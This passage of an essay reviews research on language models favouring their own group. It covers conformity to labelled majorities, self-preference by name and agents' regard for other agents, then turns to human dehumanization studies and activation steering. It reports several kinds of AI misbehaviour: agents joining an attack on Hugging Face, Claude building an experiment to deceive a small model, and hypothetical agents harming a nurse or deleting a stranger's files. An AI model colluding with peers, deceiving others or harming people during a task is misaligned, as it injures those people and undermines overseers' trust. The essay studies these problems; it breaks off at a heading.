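While Wang and colleagues had agents hand out points, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, studied whose opinions models follow. They gave 12 models questions with one correct answer, on subjects ranging from the lengths of lines to science and logic. Each model also saw seven other participants give the same wrong answer. The researchers counted how often a model switched to that answer from the one it gave on its own.

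When the participants had no group labels, this happened in 13.3% of trials. The researchers then told the models that some participants were AI and others human, that they came from different model families, or that they belonged to a "blue" or a "green" group. The last row of the table gives the results of a 1990 experiment on people by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, which Soffer and colleagues used as a comparison.

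| Who was answering, and how the groups differed | No labels | Wrong majority from own group | Wrong majority from other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models: AI or human | 13.3% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Models: own or another model family | 13.3% | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Models: blue or green | 13.3% | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| People (Abrams and colleagues) | 32% | 58% | 8% |

The models conformed more to a wrong answer when the majority was labelled as AI than when it was unlabelled, but the increase was only about 4 percentage points, compared with 26 in people. A human majority did not significantly reduce conformity, whereas a majority from the other colour group cut it by about two thirds. If the models were especially biased toward AI and against humans, a human majority should have reduced conformity more than a majority from an arbitrary colour group. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models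 to defer to human input may keep them from discounting human answers as they do those of other outgroups. Alternatively, the models may have assumed that unlabelled study participants were human.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of the effect. The unlabelled majority then persuaded them in only 6.7% of trials, and the labels "AI" and "human" no longer made a significant difference. This is reassuring for systems that reason at length, but Soffer and colleagues point out that, to save money, companies may send many requests to smaller models that answer immediately.

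In people, a single ally who gives the right answer sharply reduces conformity. In the models, without step-by-step reasoning, a correct ally from the other group increased conformity to a wrong majority from the model's own group. It rose to 21.4%, averaged over the three kinds of group. The increase was smallest when the ally was human, but a person overseeing a team of AI agents still can't assume that a lone correct dissenter will reduce conformity, as one does among people.

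The favouritism also appears when the groups have no names. In *Truth or Tribe* (2026), Lei, Wang and colleagues gave agents detailed human characters and treated a peer with a similar character as the ingroup. After answering a question correctly on its own, an agent heard a different wrong answer from each of two peers, one similar and one dissimilar. All three models tested adopted the similar peer's error more often. The bias shrank when the researchers removed the character descriptions but kept the answers, which indicates that it came from the identities.

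Other evidence on whether language models favour AI or humans is mixed. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito et al., 2025) reported that language models favour text written by language models. This could reflect loyalty to AI, but it could equally reflect a preference for a familiar style. Earlier experiments used a trust game, in which one player decides how much money to send to a partner, who then decides how much to give back. As later researchers summarize it, *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) found the opposite bias, with most models sending less money to AI partners than to humans.

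### Loyalty to a name

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) avoided the problem of style by giving models only names to judge. They gave each model a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "love" and "war", and asked it to write one of two AI models' names beside each word. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all favoured themselves. On average, 87% to 98% of their choices paired a pleasant word with their own name or an unpleasant word with a rival's.

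When the researchers reached GPT-4o through the interface that programmers use, the preference vanished and its choices split almost evenly. That version had no instruction telling it that it was ChatGPT, and when asked, it readily said it was Claude. Adding one sentence that stated its real identity restored the preference. When the researchers told it that it was Gemini, it almost always favoured Gemini over GPT. Models even came to prefer "Kingo", a model that doesn't exist, when told that they were Kingo.

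Lehr and colleagues considered whether reading the name "ChatGPT" was enough to make the model favor it. The instruction "You are not ChatGPT" contains the same name but did not produce the same preference. They also considered whether the model was playing a role to please the user. Adding an instruction to be neutral and unbiased left Gemini's preference unchanged, but this is a weak test, because a model playing a role may keep playing it when told to be unbiased.

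Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied how models treat one another while working, whereas tests using word lists involve no one who could be harmed. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for others' own sake, how one's actions might help or harm them. They tested five models in seven situations. In one, a model's jobs filled a shared computing queue, and it could give up places to another agent that was unable to start. In another, the model managed an agent whose code had drawn insulting comments, and the researchers checked whether the model comforted the agent.

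Two of the five models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed more regard for members of their own model family. Grok 4.3 treated other Grok models worse than models from other families. On average across the situations, a model's treatment of its own family and of others differed by at most 13 percentage points. The bias also varied by situation. Claude showed almost none when it managed another agent or met one on a message board, while Gemini's bias came mainly from those two situations.

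Cassel and colleagues gave Claude a task in which it could share resources with another agent, and changed the agent's label to find out what Claude was responding to. Claude shared 51% of the time with GPT-5.5 labeled as Claude, but only 15% of the time with a real Claude labeled as GPT. Once the researchers accounted for the label, the other agent's actual identity made no significant difference.

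Claude's explanations would not have revealed this bias. It cited efficiency in 76% of the sessions where it shared with an agent labelled Claude, and the need to focus on its own task in 87% of those where it refused an agent with another label. Yet it had rated the two models as about equally capable. These explanations resemble biased reasoning in people, as when an employer always finds that the candidate from his old school is the "better fit". Cassel and colleagues do not know what causes the bias. They suggest that a model might reasonably trust its own family more because it can expect similar reasoning, but Claude never gave this reason in its visible text. Every recipient was an AI model, so the results don't show whether any of the five models would favour AI over a person.

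### Favouritism without dehumanization

Most of these experiments measured favouritism towards a model's own group, and few measured how the model regarded outsiders. Favouritism doesn't require a low opinion of outsiders, just as a father can give his daughter the largest slice of cake without thinking less of her friends. Student 32 took 14 points from an outsider, but its explanation contained no insult or suggestion that the outsider would not mind. It considered both pupils and gave the outsider less weight. Similarly, a model that ignores the green group's answers is discounting their judgment, which is different from denying that they have feelings.

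Hou and colleagues' study comes closest to measuring dehumanization, since attributing weaker feelings to someone is a mild way of denying them a mind. But it involved no decision that could hurt anyone. Wang and colleagues' experiment involved such a decision but didn't measure whether the agents attributed less of a mind to outsiders. The bias in these studies came from the labels alone, before any conflict. None of the studies followed a model from a conflict of interest to a lower view of its victim and then to harm, which is the order that the argument from people to AI requires.

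One of Claude's remarks in Cassel and colleagues' study resembles the human sequence. The researchers asked Claude to build an experiment that would deceive another AI model with a false promise to donate money to charity. Claude went ahead, reasoning that "lying to a 0.5B parameter model isn't a meaningful ethical issue". Parameters are a model's internal numbers, and a model with half a billion of them is very small. Claude had a task to finish, and its low estimate of the other model's moral status removed an objection to finishing it. But the estimate may well be correct, and Claude generally showed more concern for larger models. To show motivated derogation, researchers would have to find that the estimate fell when Claude had more to gain from the lie.

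The evidence that models absorb favouritism from human text is stronger than the evidence that they absorb dehumanization. Hu and colleagues tested the link to text by training models further on partisan writing. The models showed substantially less bias when the researchers removed sentences expressing solidarity with the ingroup or hostility to the outgroup before training. A model's favouritism toward its own family may also come from later training, which could teach it to speak well of the company that made it.

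### Group identity or familiar pattern

A model may favour its own side because it in some sense identifies with a group, or because it is continuing a familiar kind of text in which people stick together. Lehr and colleagues found that the preference followed whatever the model took itself to be, which suggests that something like identity matters. Signs of group identity have also appeared outside the laboratory. In a 2026 incident, hundreds of OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soffer and colleagues note that the agents called themselves "the swarm" and "the collective". The evaluation organization METR found that agents joined out of a general inclination to help their peers, but Cassel and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether this inclination came from concern for the other agents' welfare.

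The experiments mostly favour the second explanation. An identity is shallow if one sentence can replace it with "Kingo", and loyalty to AI would not explain why blue and green labels produced the strongest rejection of outsiders. Human group bias can also start from an arbitrary label, so shallowness alone does not make the models unlike people. But people also have loyalties that they held before the experiment and keep after it. For most of these models, researchers have shown only a bias that appears with a cue and weakens when the cue is removed.

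A bias that depends on cues about group membership should fade when developers remove them, whereas one rooted in a lasting identity would survive and might influence decisions even when nobody mentioned groups. But these cues are common in ordinary use. Companies routinely tell a model its name at the start of a conversation, and agents that work together often know which model they are dealing with. Even a bias that depends on cues could therefore affect many decisions, such as whether an agent reports a mistake by a copy of itself.

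### Protection that depends on a belief

The results on how models treat humans are more encouraging than the title of Wang and colleagues' paper suggests. Their agents stopped favouring their own side when they believed the others were human. The models in Soffer and colleagues' study did not significantly discount human majorities, and most models in the older trust games sent more money to humans than to AI. Training to serve people may have outweighed the bias in the text the models learned from. Some retrained models say that AI is superior to humans, but their personas have changed.

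A weakness of the norm about humans is that it applies only when an agent believes it is dealing with one. An agent that handles insurance claims sees a number, a form and perhaps some emails, any of which another program could have produced. If it concludes that no person is involved, it won't apply the norm. A prison guard who calls inmates animals can see that they are people, whereas the agent may have failed to recognize that the claimant is a person and would treat them fairly if it knew. An agent can also doubt that it is dealing with a human when it suspects that its whole situation is a test.

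Developers are unlikely to catch this failure by searching an agent's reasoning for contempt, because the agent may not mention the person at all, or may cite efficiency, as Claude did. A better sign is a change in treatment when only the label changes. A developer could give an agent the same insurance claim three times, describing the claimant as a human, an AI agent or unverified. If the unverified claimant fares worse than the human, the agent's fairness depends on believing that the claimant is human, which it will often be unable to check.

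For tasks such as judging an answer, the simplest remedy is to hide who gave it. Soffer and colleagues recommend collecting each agent's judgment before it sees the others', and the most effective instruction that Lei and colleagues tried was to disregard identity and judge arguments on their merits. But hiding identities would be risky where people can get hurt, because it could also remove the cue that protects them. In those settings, developers need to make agents' knowledge of who is human more reliable. Wang and colleagues tested a safeguard that stopped agents from storing unverified claims about who was human and replaced those claims with a note that the agent couldn't tell. Even under the strongest doubt they had induced, the agents' choices returned to between columns 6.7 and 7, with no significant bias. Developers could go further and have agents treat anyone who might be human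 as human until they have good evidence otherwise, although the agents would then sometimes give software consideration it didn't need.

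## The view that dehumanization explains little harm even among people

The two views described so far both assume that dehumanization often helps people to be cruel, though they disagree about AI. Some philosophers and psychologists doubt this assumption. They argue that people commit much of their worst violence against victims they fully recognize as human, and sometimes because they recognize them as human.

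### Cruelty that needs a victim with a mind

The philosopher Kate Manne made this case in a 2016 article, "Humanism: A Critique". According to The Hedgehog Review's *Who Do We Think We Are?* (2021), she criticized theories of dehumanization for overstating how far recognizing others as human leads us to treat them decently. She has also pointed to the kinds of harm perpetrators choose. Someone getting rid of rats doesn't make one rat watch another die, or kill a rat in public to warn the rest. Torturers and lynch mobs have done such things to people, and these acts make sense only if the victims can feel terror or shame and understand a threat.

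Johannes Lang, who studied violence in the Nazi camps, has made a related argument, as has the psychologist Paul Bloom in a 2017 *New Yorker* essay. People who punish or take revenge also assume that their target has a mind. A man who scratches his ex-wife's car after a divorce hearing wants her to be upset, and ideally to know why. *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) recounts a much worse case that Manne discusses. Elliot Rodger, who carried out a mass shooting in Isla Vista, California, in 2014, said he was punishing women for ignoring him and choosing other men. His rage came from knowing that women could think, love and choose.

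Such perpetrators are fully aware of their victims and count the victims' suffering as a reason to go ahead. Concern for people can therefore fail even in someone who is neither blind to them nor indifferent to their suffering.

### Seven challenges to the hypothesis

The psychologist Harriet Over combined these arguments into a broader critique, *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2019). She takes the hypothesis to be that people see the victims of group violence as similar to animals or objects, and that seeing them this way weakens a natural reluctance to hurt them.

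Much of the evidence for the first claim comes from propaganda, and Over thinks researchers have read it selectively. People also compare their own side to animals. Propagandists in Rwanda called Tutsis snakes, but the American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on a flag to represent themselves. Hateful writing is also full of words that apply only to humans. A 1939 Nazi text by Hermann Esser calls Jews weeds, parasites and worms, but also swindlers, thieves and deceivers. Laboratory evidence that white Americans associate black Americans with apes does not show that they think the two are alike, just as a rat can learn to associate a grey square with food without trying to eat the square.

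Over makes a similar objection to theories in which people deny outsiders a mind or human traits. People who despise drug addicts often call them greedy and weak-willed, which are judgments about their minds. Nick Haslam's list of human traits includes warmth and refinement but not spite or disloyalty, though hardly anyone would attribute disloyalty to an appliance. Over attributes the omission to the question he asked. People asked how humans differ from other animals think of civility, but they would probably think of greed and jealousy if asked how humans differ from angels. If the list included those vices, outsiders might seem more human than insiders.

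Her last two challenges concern the link to harm. She argues that seeing someone as human can put them in danger, because only a human can be a traitor or a criminal who deserves to suffer. She also argues that seeing a creature as less than human often does it no harm. Parents adore their babies without thinking they are rational or refined. In Britain, the RSPCA, an animal charity, receives substantially more in donations than Shelter, the best-known charity for homeless people.

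Over explains animal insults as an efficient way to say several bad things at once. "Louse" suggests that a group is threatening, dirty, low in status and all alike. Repeatedly calling people pandas would be odd but not very offensive, even though pandas are no more human than lice.

The comparison with babies and pets is the weakest part of the critique. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that being seen as human is one protection, which dehumanization removes, and affection is another. A pet dog is safe because its owner loves it, but a stranger whom nobody loves may depend on being recognized as a person. The critique does identify a testable problem, though. If the traits that researchers treat as human are nearly all attractive, their experiments may be measuring dislike rather than dehumanization.

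### Less human or just less likeable

Bastian, Denson and Haslam (2013), in *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, found that people recommended harsher punishment for offenders they saw as lacking human traits. The link remained after the researchers controlled for moral outrage, and differences in how much participants liked the offenders did not explain it. Brennan, Enock and Over (2024), in *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*, retested the finding in six studies.

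The researchers first reproduced the link between dehumanizing offenders and punishing them harshly. One hundred participants read about five violent crimes, such as a pub fight in which "Charlie" stabbed a customer with a broken glass. They rated each offender on traits such as "refined" and "civilized", then rated how harsh the punishment should be from 0 to 100. The less participants credited the offenders with these uniquely human traits, the harsher the punishment they chose. The same was true of another hundred participants who read about thefts.

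In the next two studies, with 130 participants each, half the participants rated the offenders on unpleasant human traits instead, such as "corrupt", "arrogant" and "bitter". Each extra point for the unpleasant traits went with 0.65 points more punishment, while each extra point for the pleasant ones went with 0.43 points less. If being seen as human protected people, the unpleasant traits should also have gone with less punishment.

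In the fifth study, an experiment, Brennan and colleagues described prisoners to 136 participants in one of four ways. The participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with granting each prisoner parole.

| Traits in the description | Desirable | Undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to humans | 78.0 (cultured, civilized, sophisticated, moral) | 27.9 (corrupt, controlling, arrogant, bitter) |
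| Shared with animals | 77.6 (energetic, trusting, genuine, curious) | 49.8 (uncultured, unrefined, unsophisticated, stupid) |

Describing a prisoner in uniquely human terms gave no advantage when the traits were good and a large disadvantage when they were bad. A sixth study replaced the animal traits with robotic ones, such as "efficient" and "cold". The desirability of the traits again made a difference of about 40 points, but their humanness made no significant difference.

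The parole results are harder to interpret than they look. Parole depends on whether a prisoner is likely to offend again, and "corrupt" bears on that more than "unrefined" does. Participants were also much less willing to release the prisoners described as uncultured and unrefined, whom Haslam's account would call dehumanized, than the civilized ones. Still, that account doesn't explain why participants were least willing to release the corrupt prisoners, who have more human vices.

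Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?*, looked for the same problem in research on emotions. Infrahumanization researchers had usually taken care to include both pleasant and unpleasant emotions. But guilt and remorse, though unpleasant to feel, reflect well on the person who feels them, while anger does not. An experiment that uses remorse as its uniquely human emotion and anger as its animal one may show only that people think outsiders are less kind.

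Bunce and colleagues asked 600 people to rate 250 emotion words. One group of 200 rated how uniquely human each emotion was, another 200 rated how pleasant it was, and the other 200 rated how kind a person who often felt it was likely to be. The researchers then checked the words used in 152 published studies. In 121 of them (80%), the uniquely human emotions were also the ones linked to kinder people, at least among the pleasant or the unpleasant words. This was the bias they expected, and it appeared in 21 of the 22 studies in the ten most cited papers. The bias ran the other way in 25 studies, and only six showed none.

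To see whether this mattered, they asked 140 right-wing British Christians how strongly Christians and Muslims feel various emotions. With the most biased word list from the earlier studies, participants rated uniquely human emotions at 70.2 for Christians and 60.6 for Muslims, but shared emotions almost equally, at 63.9 and 63.2. This classic infrahumanization pattern disappeared with the best-matched list, where participants rated Christians higher than Muslims by 4.6 points for uniquely human emotions and 4.3 for shared ones.

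So it looks doubtful that people reserve the uniquely human emotions for their own group. But even with the fairer list, participants attributed somewhat less of both kinds of emotion to Muslims. That might be a different, mild form of dehumanization, in which people credit outsiders with slightly less inner life overall. This pattern is also closer to what Hou and colleagues measured in language models, which rated the same feelings as weaker in outsiders.

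### Whether responsibility makes people deny their victims' feelings

People might also dehumanize victims after harm has been done, to ease their guilt over it. In earlier studies, participants who read that humans had killed many aliens attributed fewer uniquely human emotions to the aliens, and Serbian participants attributed fewer to Bosnian Muslims when reminded of their group's responsibility for genocide. However, some of the samples were small, and the crucial statistical test was not always significant.

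In *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?*, Brennan, Enock and colleagues (2025) tested for the effect in three studies, each with 252 British residents. In the first study, one group read that climate change was hurting people in Lagos, Nigeria, and that British residents shared the blame. A second group read that oil companies were responsible for the same harm, and a third read about life in Lagos with no mention of harm. All three groups then rated how much people in Lagos typically felt each of 16 emotions.

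Whether Britain or oil companies were responsible made no significant difference to how participants rated the victims' pleasant human emotions, such as hope and love. The ratings were 53.9 out of 100 when Britain was responsible and 50.7 when oil companies were, a small difference in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction. Ratings of fear, sadness, anger and disgust were much higher in the two groups that read about harm (67.7 in both) than in the group that did not (43.1). Participants seem simply to have inferred that people in trouble feel worse. A second study found the same pattern for workers in the factories that supply cheap clothes.

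The third study again asked about people in Lagos, using 64 emotions. In all three groups, participants attributed an emotion less to people in Lagos the more they considered it uniquely human. This could reflect infrahumanization, but participants did not rate British people, so they may think everyone feels disillusion less often than joy. Responsibility again had no detectable effect.

This is good evidence against a general tendency to dehumanize anyone whom one's group has hurt, but weaker evidence about people who do the hurting themselves. Those people, such as a factory owner who has just locked the fire exit, have more to excuse. The texts raised participants' sense of British responsibility by 11 to 19 points on a 100-point scale, but no participant had to decide whether to harm anyone or stood to gain from doing so.

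### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

Rai and colleagues propose a distinction between two kinds of violence that makes sense of much of this evidence. In instrumental violence, the perpetrator hurts someone to get something else, without particularly wanting to hurt them. Their example, in Behavioral Scientist's *Our Enemies Are Human. That's Why We Want To Kill Them*, is shooting someone to steal their money. In moral violence, the perpetrator thinks the victim deserves it. Dehumanization should make instrumental violence easier by weakening the inhibition against it, but it should not help with moral violence, because a victim without a mind can't deserve punishment or understand it.

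They measured dehumanization as the denial of a mind by asking how capable the victim was of planning, of feeling pain, of love and compassion, and of anger and hatred. Including hatred makes it harder to explain a low score as mere dislike.

In the first experiment, with 187 participants, those who saw less of a mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals were more likely to approve of sweatshop goods and animal experiments. The correlation was −0.39, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse relationship. For approval of executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers, the correlation was −0.01. In the second experiment, 101 participants judged a single type of violence, drone strikes. Those who saw less of a mind in Iraqi civilians were more likely to approve of strikes that also killed civilians (−0.34). Approval of strikes on Islamic State terrorists was not significantly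 correlated with how much of a mind participants saw in the terrorists (0.11).

These correlations can't establish causation. In the third experiment, 363 participants imagined they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Half read only that he was a man. The others read that he was John, 29, with brown hair and eyes, ambitious and imaginative but high-strung and insecure. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to do it for money was 4.64 for the undescribed man and 3.90 for John. Willingness to do it as punishment was 4.04 for the undescribed man and 4.13 for John. The pattern fits the theory, but the difference between the two motives fell just short of statistical significance. The undescribed man was also more unknown than dehumanized, and people may find it easier to hurt someone they have heard nothing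 about.

The last two experiments reversed the order. In each, about 350 people imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin, either for $10 or because the stranger was evil and enjoyed making others suffer, and then rated the stranger's mind from 1 to 5. Comparison groups read about the same strangers but did not imagine hurting them. The stranger was awake in one experiment and asleep in the other. People attribute less of a mind to a sleeping person to begin with.

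| Stranger | Pricked for money | Not pricked | Evil stranger, pricked as punishment | Evil stranger, not pricked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 3.91 | 4.46 | 3.98 | 3.78 |
| Asleep | 2.99 | 2.85 | 3.60 | 2.98 |

When the stranger was awake, imagining a profit from hurting him lowered participants' ratings of his mind by about half a point, but imagining punishing him did not. When the evil stranger was asleep, imagining punishing him raised the ratings, as if participants wanted the person they punished to have a mind.

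The result for the waking stranger is the closest evidence here of motivated derogation under controlled conditions, because a reason to harm came first and the lower view of the victim followed. But it involved an imaginary pinprick for a small imaginary payment, so it gives little indication of how large the effect would be when someone acts. *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind*, a study of attitudes to animals, offers modest further support. It found that seeing animals as able to feel was associated with weaker intentions to harm them for gain, although the overall effect of the experimental treatment could have been zero.

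The division also limits what the punishment studies show. Sentencing an offender is moral harm, so Rai and colleagues would predict that denying the offender's humanity makes little difference there. The finding that bitter and corrupt prisoners fare worst doesn't show how a person treats someone who is merely in the way.

### What defenders of the concept reply

Over's critique appeared in 2021 alongside several responses. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, called her target an unrecognizable straw man. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, thought she attacked an exaggerated version of the claims but raised questions the field needed to ask. If dehumanization is a matter of degree, a propagandist can credit Jews with cunning and still regard them as less than fully human.

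A weakness of this defence is that it leaves open which missing qualities count. The psychologists Nour Kteily and Alexander Landry have proposed that dehumanizing someone means seeing them as less than the ideal human. Brennan and colleagues object that this would make almost every unflattering judgment dehumanizing, including those we make about people we love.

David Livingstone Smith instead holds that dehumanizers see their victims as human in appearance but subhuman in essence, and that this contradiction makes the victims seem uncanny. This would explain why Esser called the same people worms and swindlers, and why killers humiliate those they describe as vermin. Smith can therefore accept most of Manne's examples. But if both human and animal descriptions fit the theory, propaganda alone can hardly count against it, and its supporters need other evidence that the belief in a subhuman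 essence is real and contributes to the killing.

In their 2026 process account, Vaes and colleagues argue that the contradiction is part of how dehumanization works, because people can deny a mind only after detecting it. They concede that short lists of human traits are a weak measure of dehumanization, because a different list might reverse the result. But they describe a study that instead asked participants how human each trait was and how typical it was of each group. It found that people dehumanized outsiders to a degree that dislike alone did not explain.

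They also favour measures that don't use words. Turning a picture of a face or body upside down normally makes it harder to recognize, but hardly affects the recognition of objects. In studies they review, it did not affect recognition of sexualized women or alleged criminals either, as if participants were processing them more like things. Such tests avoid the objection about flattering traits, but they don't show that people who process a face this way are more willing to hurt the person.

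Different measures of dehumanization also often disagree. *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization*, a study of how children judge gender-nonconforming peers, cites work in which people openly rated many groups as less human but did not attribute fewer human traits or emotions to them. *Dehumanization and mass violence*, an analysis of Nazi propaganda, notes that there is little empirical evidence linking dehumanization to mass violence.

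Smith, Vaes and colleagues, and the critics all accept that perpetrators usually recognize their victims as human at some level. They disagree about whether perpetrators then downgrade the victim, and whether that makes the harm more likely. On the present evidence, downgrading plausibly makes harm more likely when people act for gain, but there is little sign that it does when they think the victim deserves to be harmed.

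### Consequences for the comparison with AI

If people often harm those they fully recognize as human, an AI's accurate understanding of people would not prevent it from harming them. Over warns that encouraging a majority to reflect on a group's humanity could backfire if it draws attention to the group's supposed malice.

Moral harm also weakens the third premise of the argument from people to AI, that an agent overcomes its restraint by ceasing to see the victim as a person. Rai and colleagues describe another way this happens, in which the motive becomes strong enough to override the restraint. This could happen in an AI agent without hatred. Suppose an agent guarding a hospital's drug supply concludes from the records that a nurse is stealing morphine. It might lock her out mid-shift and report her to the licensing board, even though it correctly predicted that she would be frightened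 and might lose her career. If the records are wrong, the agent's error was in judging her guilty.

Here too, developers would probably find no dehumanization in the agent's reasoning, but the agent might call the nurse dishonest or manipulative, words that apply only to people. Accusations of bad faith, especially against someone obstructing the agent's task, may therefore be a more useful warning sign than contempt. Researchers who measure how models regard groups of people also need to include human vices in their lists of traits. Otherwise, a model that merely rates a group as unpleasant will appear to dehumanize it.

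Most of what companies ask agents to do is closer to harm for gain. An agent that deletes a stranger's files to free up space isn't acting out of hostility to the stranger. If Rai and colleagues are right, the human pattern fits these cases best. But dehumanization makes such harm easier by weakening an inhibition, so it can affect only an agent that has one. An agent with no reluctance could acknowledge the harm and proceed. An agent trained to avoid hurting people has at least something that functions as an inhibition, and it might come to judge that the files' owner won't mind.

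The pinprick experiment suggests that researchers could tell these cases apart by checking whether a model's estimate of a person's suffering falls when harming that person would help the model finish its task. If the estimate stays the same and the model harms the person anyway, the problem is how the model weighs the suffering.

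## Whether understanding people and caring about them can separate in a model

A model can accurately estimate someone's suffering and harm them anyway only if it can understand people without caring about them. The comparison with dehumanization assumes that people who understand others normally also care about them, and that it takes contempt or something like it to separate the two. Research on human empathy supports only part of this assumption.

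### Whether human empathy is automatic

In *Empathy* (2014), the psychologist Jamil Zaki divides empathy into three processes. Mind perception is noticing that someone has inner states, mentalizing is working out what those states are, and experience sharing is taking on those states oneself. Mentalizing corresponds roughly to cognitive empathy, and experience sharing to affective empathy.

Experience sharing often looks automatic. Newborns cry when they hear other babies cry. Adults copy a stranger's facial expression within a fraction of a second, without noticing. Brain regions that respond to a person's own pain also respond to someone else's, even when nobody has told the observer to empathize.

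But the response also depends on who is hurt and who is watching. In brain recordings that Zaki describes, observers responded less to the pain of outgroup members within about 200 milliseconds of seeing it. Physicians who saw needles piercing people showed a weaker response than usual after 110 milliseconds. That is probably too early for them to have felt the pain and then suppressed it, so they may never have started to share it in the usual way.

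Zaki's explanation is that people have motives to seek or avoid empathy. They avoid it when it would be painful or costly, or would make it harder to compete with someone. They seek it when the other person is happy, when they want to be close to someone, or when they want to look kind. They act on these motives by choosing which situations to enter, what to pay attention to and how to interpret what they see. In one experiment he cites, a researcher set up an unattended charity table on a busy university walkway. Passers-by kept further away when the poster showed a suffering child than when it showed a healthy one. They may have been avoiding the sadness, or they may have expected a more insistent request for money.

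This resembles Steven Byrnes's point that sympathy, if it works as a reward signal, can reward looking away. It also weakens the first premise of the argument from people to AI, that registering suffering normally holds an agent back. Someone who crosses the walkway avoids the feeling without thinking any less of the child. However, Zaki's evidence is uneven, with more than 30 experiments on some combinations of motive and strategy, such as competitors who reinterpret a rival's pain, and hardly any on others.

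### People who can empathize but often don't

People with psychopathy, a personality disorder associated with a profound lack of empathy, appear to understand others' emotions without sharing them. Scientific American's *Empathy as a choice part 2* asks whether they lack the ability to share those emotions or only the motivation.

In *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy* (2013), Harma Meffert and colleagues tested this with 18 offenders diagnosed with psychopathy and 26 other participants. Everyone watched short clips in a brain scanner of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The researchers first asked them to watch as they would watch a favourite film, then to watch again and try to feel what one of the people was feeling. Finally, the researchers did similar things to the participants' own hands,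 including slapping them, to find which brain regions responded to the real experience.

When the offenders simply watched, those regions were less active than in the other participants. When they tried to empathize, the difference shrank markedly. Valeria Gazzola, one of the researchers, concluded that psychopathy may involve a reduced tendency to empathize but a preserved ability to do so, according to Medical Xpress' *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (2013). In a later review, *Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy*, Keysers and Gazzola argued that the tendency may predict costly helping better than the ability does.

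The evidence is not conclusive. The review *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls this reading of the experiment somewhat speculative because it rests only on brain activity, which can't show that the offenders felt anything for the person in the clip. *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population* also found that psychopathic offenders' brains responded more strongly to violent scenes than other people's did, including in the insula. This finding is hard to reconcile with a generally muted response.

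The problem also seems to be partly a failure to register what others feel. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites research in which people with psychopathy did not automatically empathize with others but could deliberately take another person's perspective. If so, someone with psychopathy may often not think about what his victim feels until that information is useful to him, and the usual description of a person who knows exactly what his victim feels and doesn't care is too simple.

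### How researchers find a direction and steer with it

Researchers can look for understanding and concern separately in a language model. At each step, the model's internal activity is a long list of numbers. Researchers collect examples that show a trait, such as caring replies, and examples that lack it. They average the activity for each set, then subtract the average without the trait from the average with it. The result is called a direction, and it describes how the activity changes when the trait is present.

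Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for caring replies and (1, 2) for curt ones. The direction would be the difference between these averages, (2, −1). To read the trait in new activity, researchers multiply each number by the matching number in the direction and add the results. Caring replies would score 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5 on average, and curt ones 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. Steering means adding the direction to the activity while the model is writing. Activity of (2, 2) would become (4, 1), and its score would rise from 2 to 7.

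The score along the direction rises by construction, so the test is whether the model's behaviour changes too. A direction can reliably identify caring text by picking up something that accompanies care, such as a soft tone, without influencing what the model decides.

### A model that rates itself callous but perceptive

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, steered Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, toward manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. They used a tool that breaks a model's activity into many features. To choose which features to amplify, they had the model respond to 140 questionnaire items, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one, and picked three features that differed most between the two sets of responses. They compared this with amplifying three features whose labels matched words such as "narcissistic", and with simply telling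 the model to be a manipulative person.

The model then rated statements from an empathy questionnaire and its likely choices in 12 everyday situations. All scores below run from 1 to 5, and higher choice scores mean more selfish or harmful choices.

| Measure | Unsteered | Steered with contrasting features | Steered with features found by label | Told to be manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding others' emotions | 3.92 | 3.50 | 3.80 | 4.27 |
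| Caring and wanting to help | 5.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 1.83 |
| Callousness | 1.77 | 3.73 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Enjoying others' suffering | 1.25 | 2.33 | 1.93 | 4.42 |
| Choices in everyday situations | 1.38 | 2.15 | 1.33 | 4.83 |

Steering with the contrasting features raised the model's callousness by almost two points and lowered its understanding by less than half a point. The model also became more willing to report a colleague's error for its own advantage, but no more willing to hide a defect from someone buying a car. Berg and Lulla compare this to the pattern in people high in these traits, who understand emotions but don't share them.

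But the understanding score is a self-rating. The model answered each statement on a personality questionnaire with a single digit, and Berg and Lulla did not test whether it could still infer what a person in a story was feeling. The model told to be manipulative rated its understanding higher than the unsteered model did, perhaps because manipulators in novels and films are usually good at reading people. The steered model may also have been predicting how such a character would answer.

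The callousness score is also doubtful because features found by label raised it from 1.77 to 3.00 without making the model's choices any worse. A model can therefore describe itself as more callous and still choose as before. The choices themselves were single digits, from one model over five trials per condition. The study makes it plausible that concern can fall while understanding remains, but a convincing demonstration would have to measure both in the model's behavior.

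### Easy to read, hard to control

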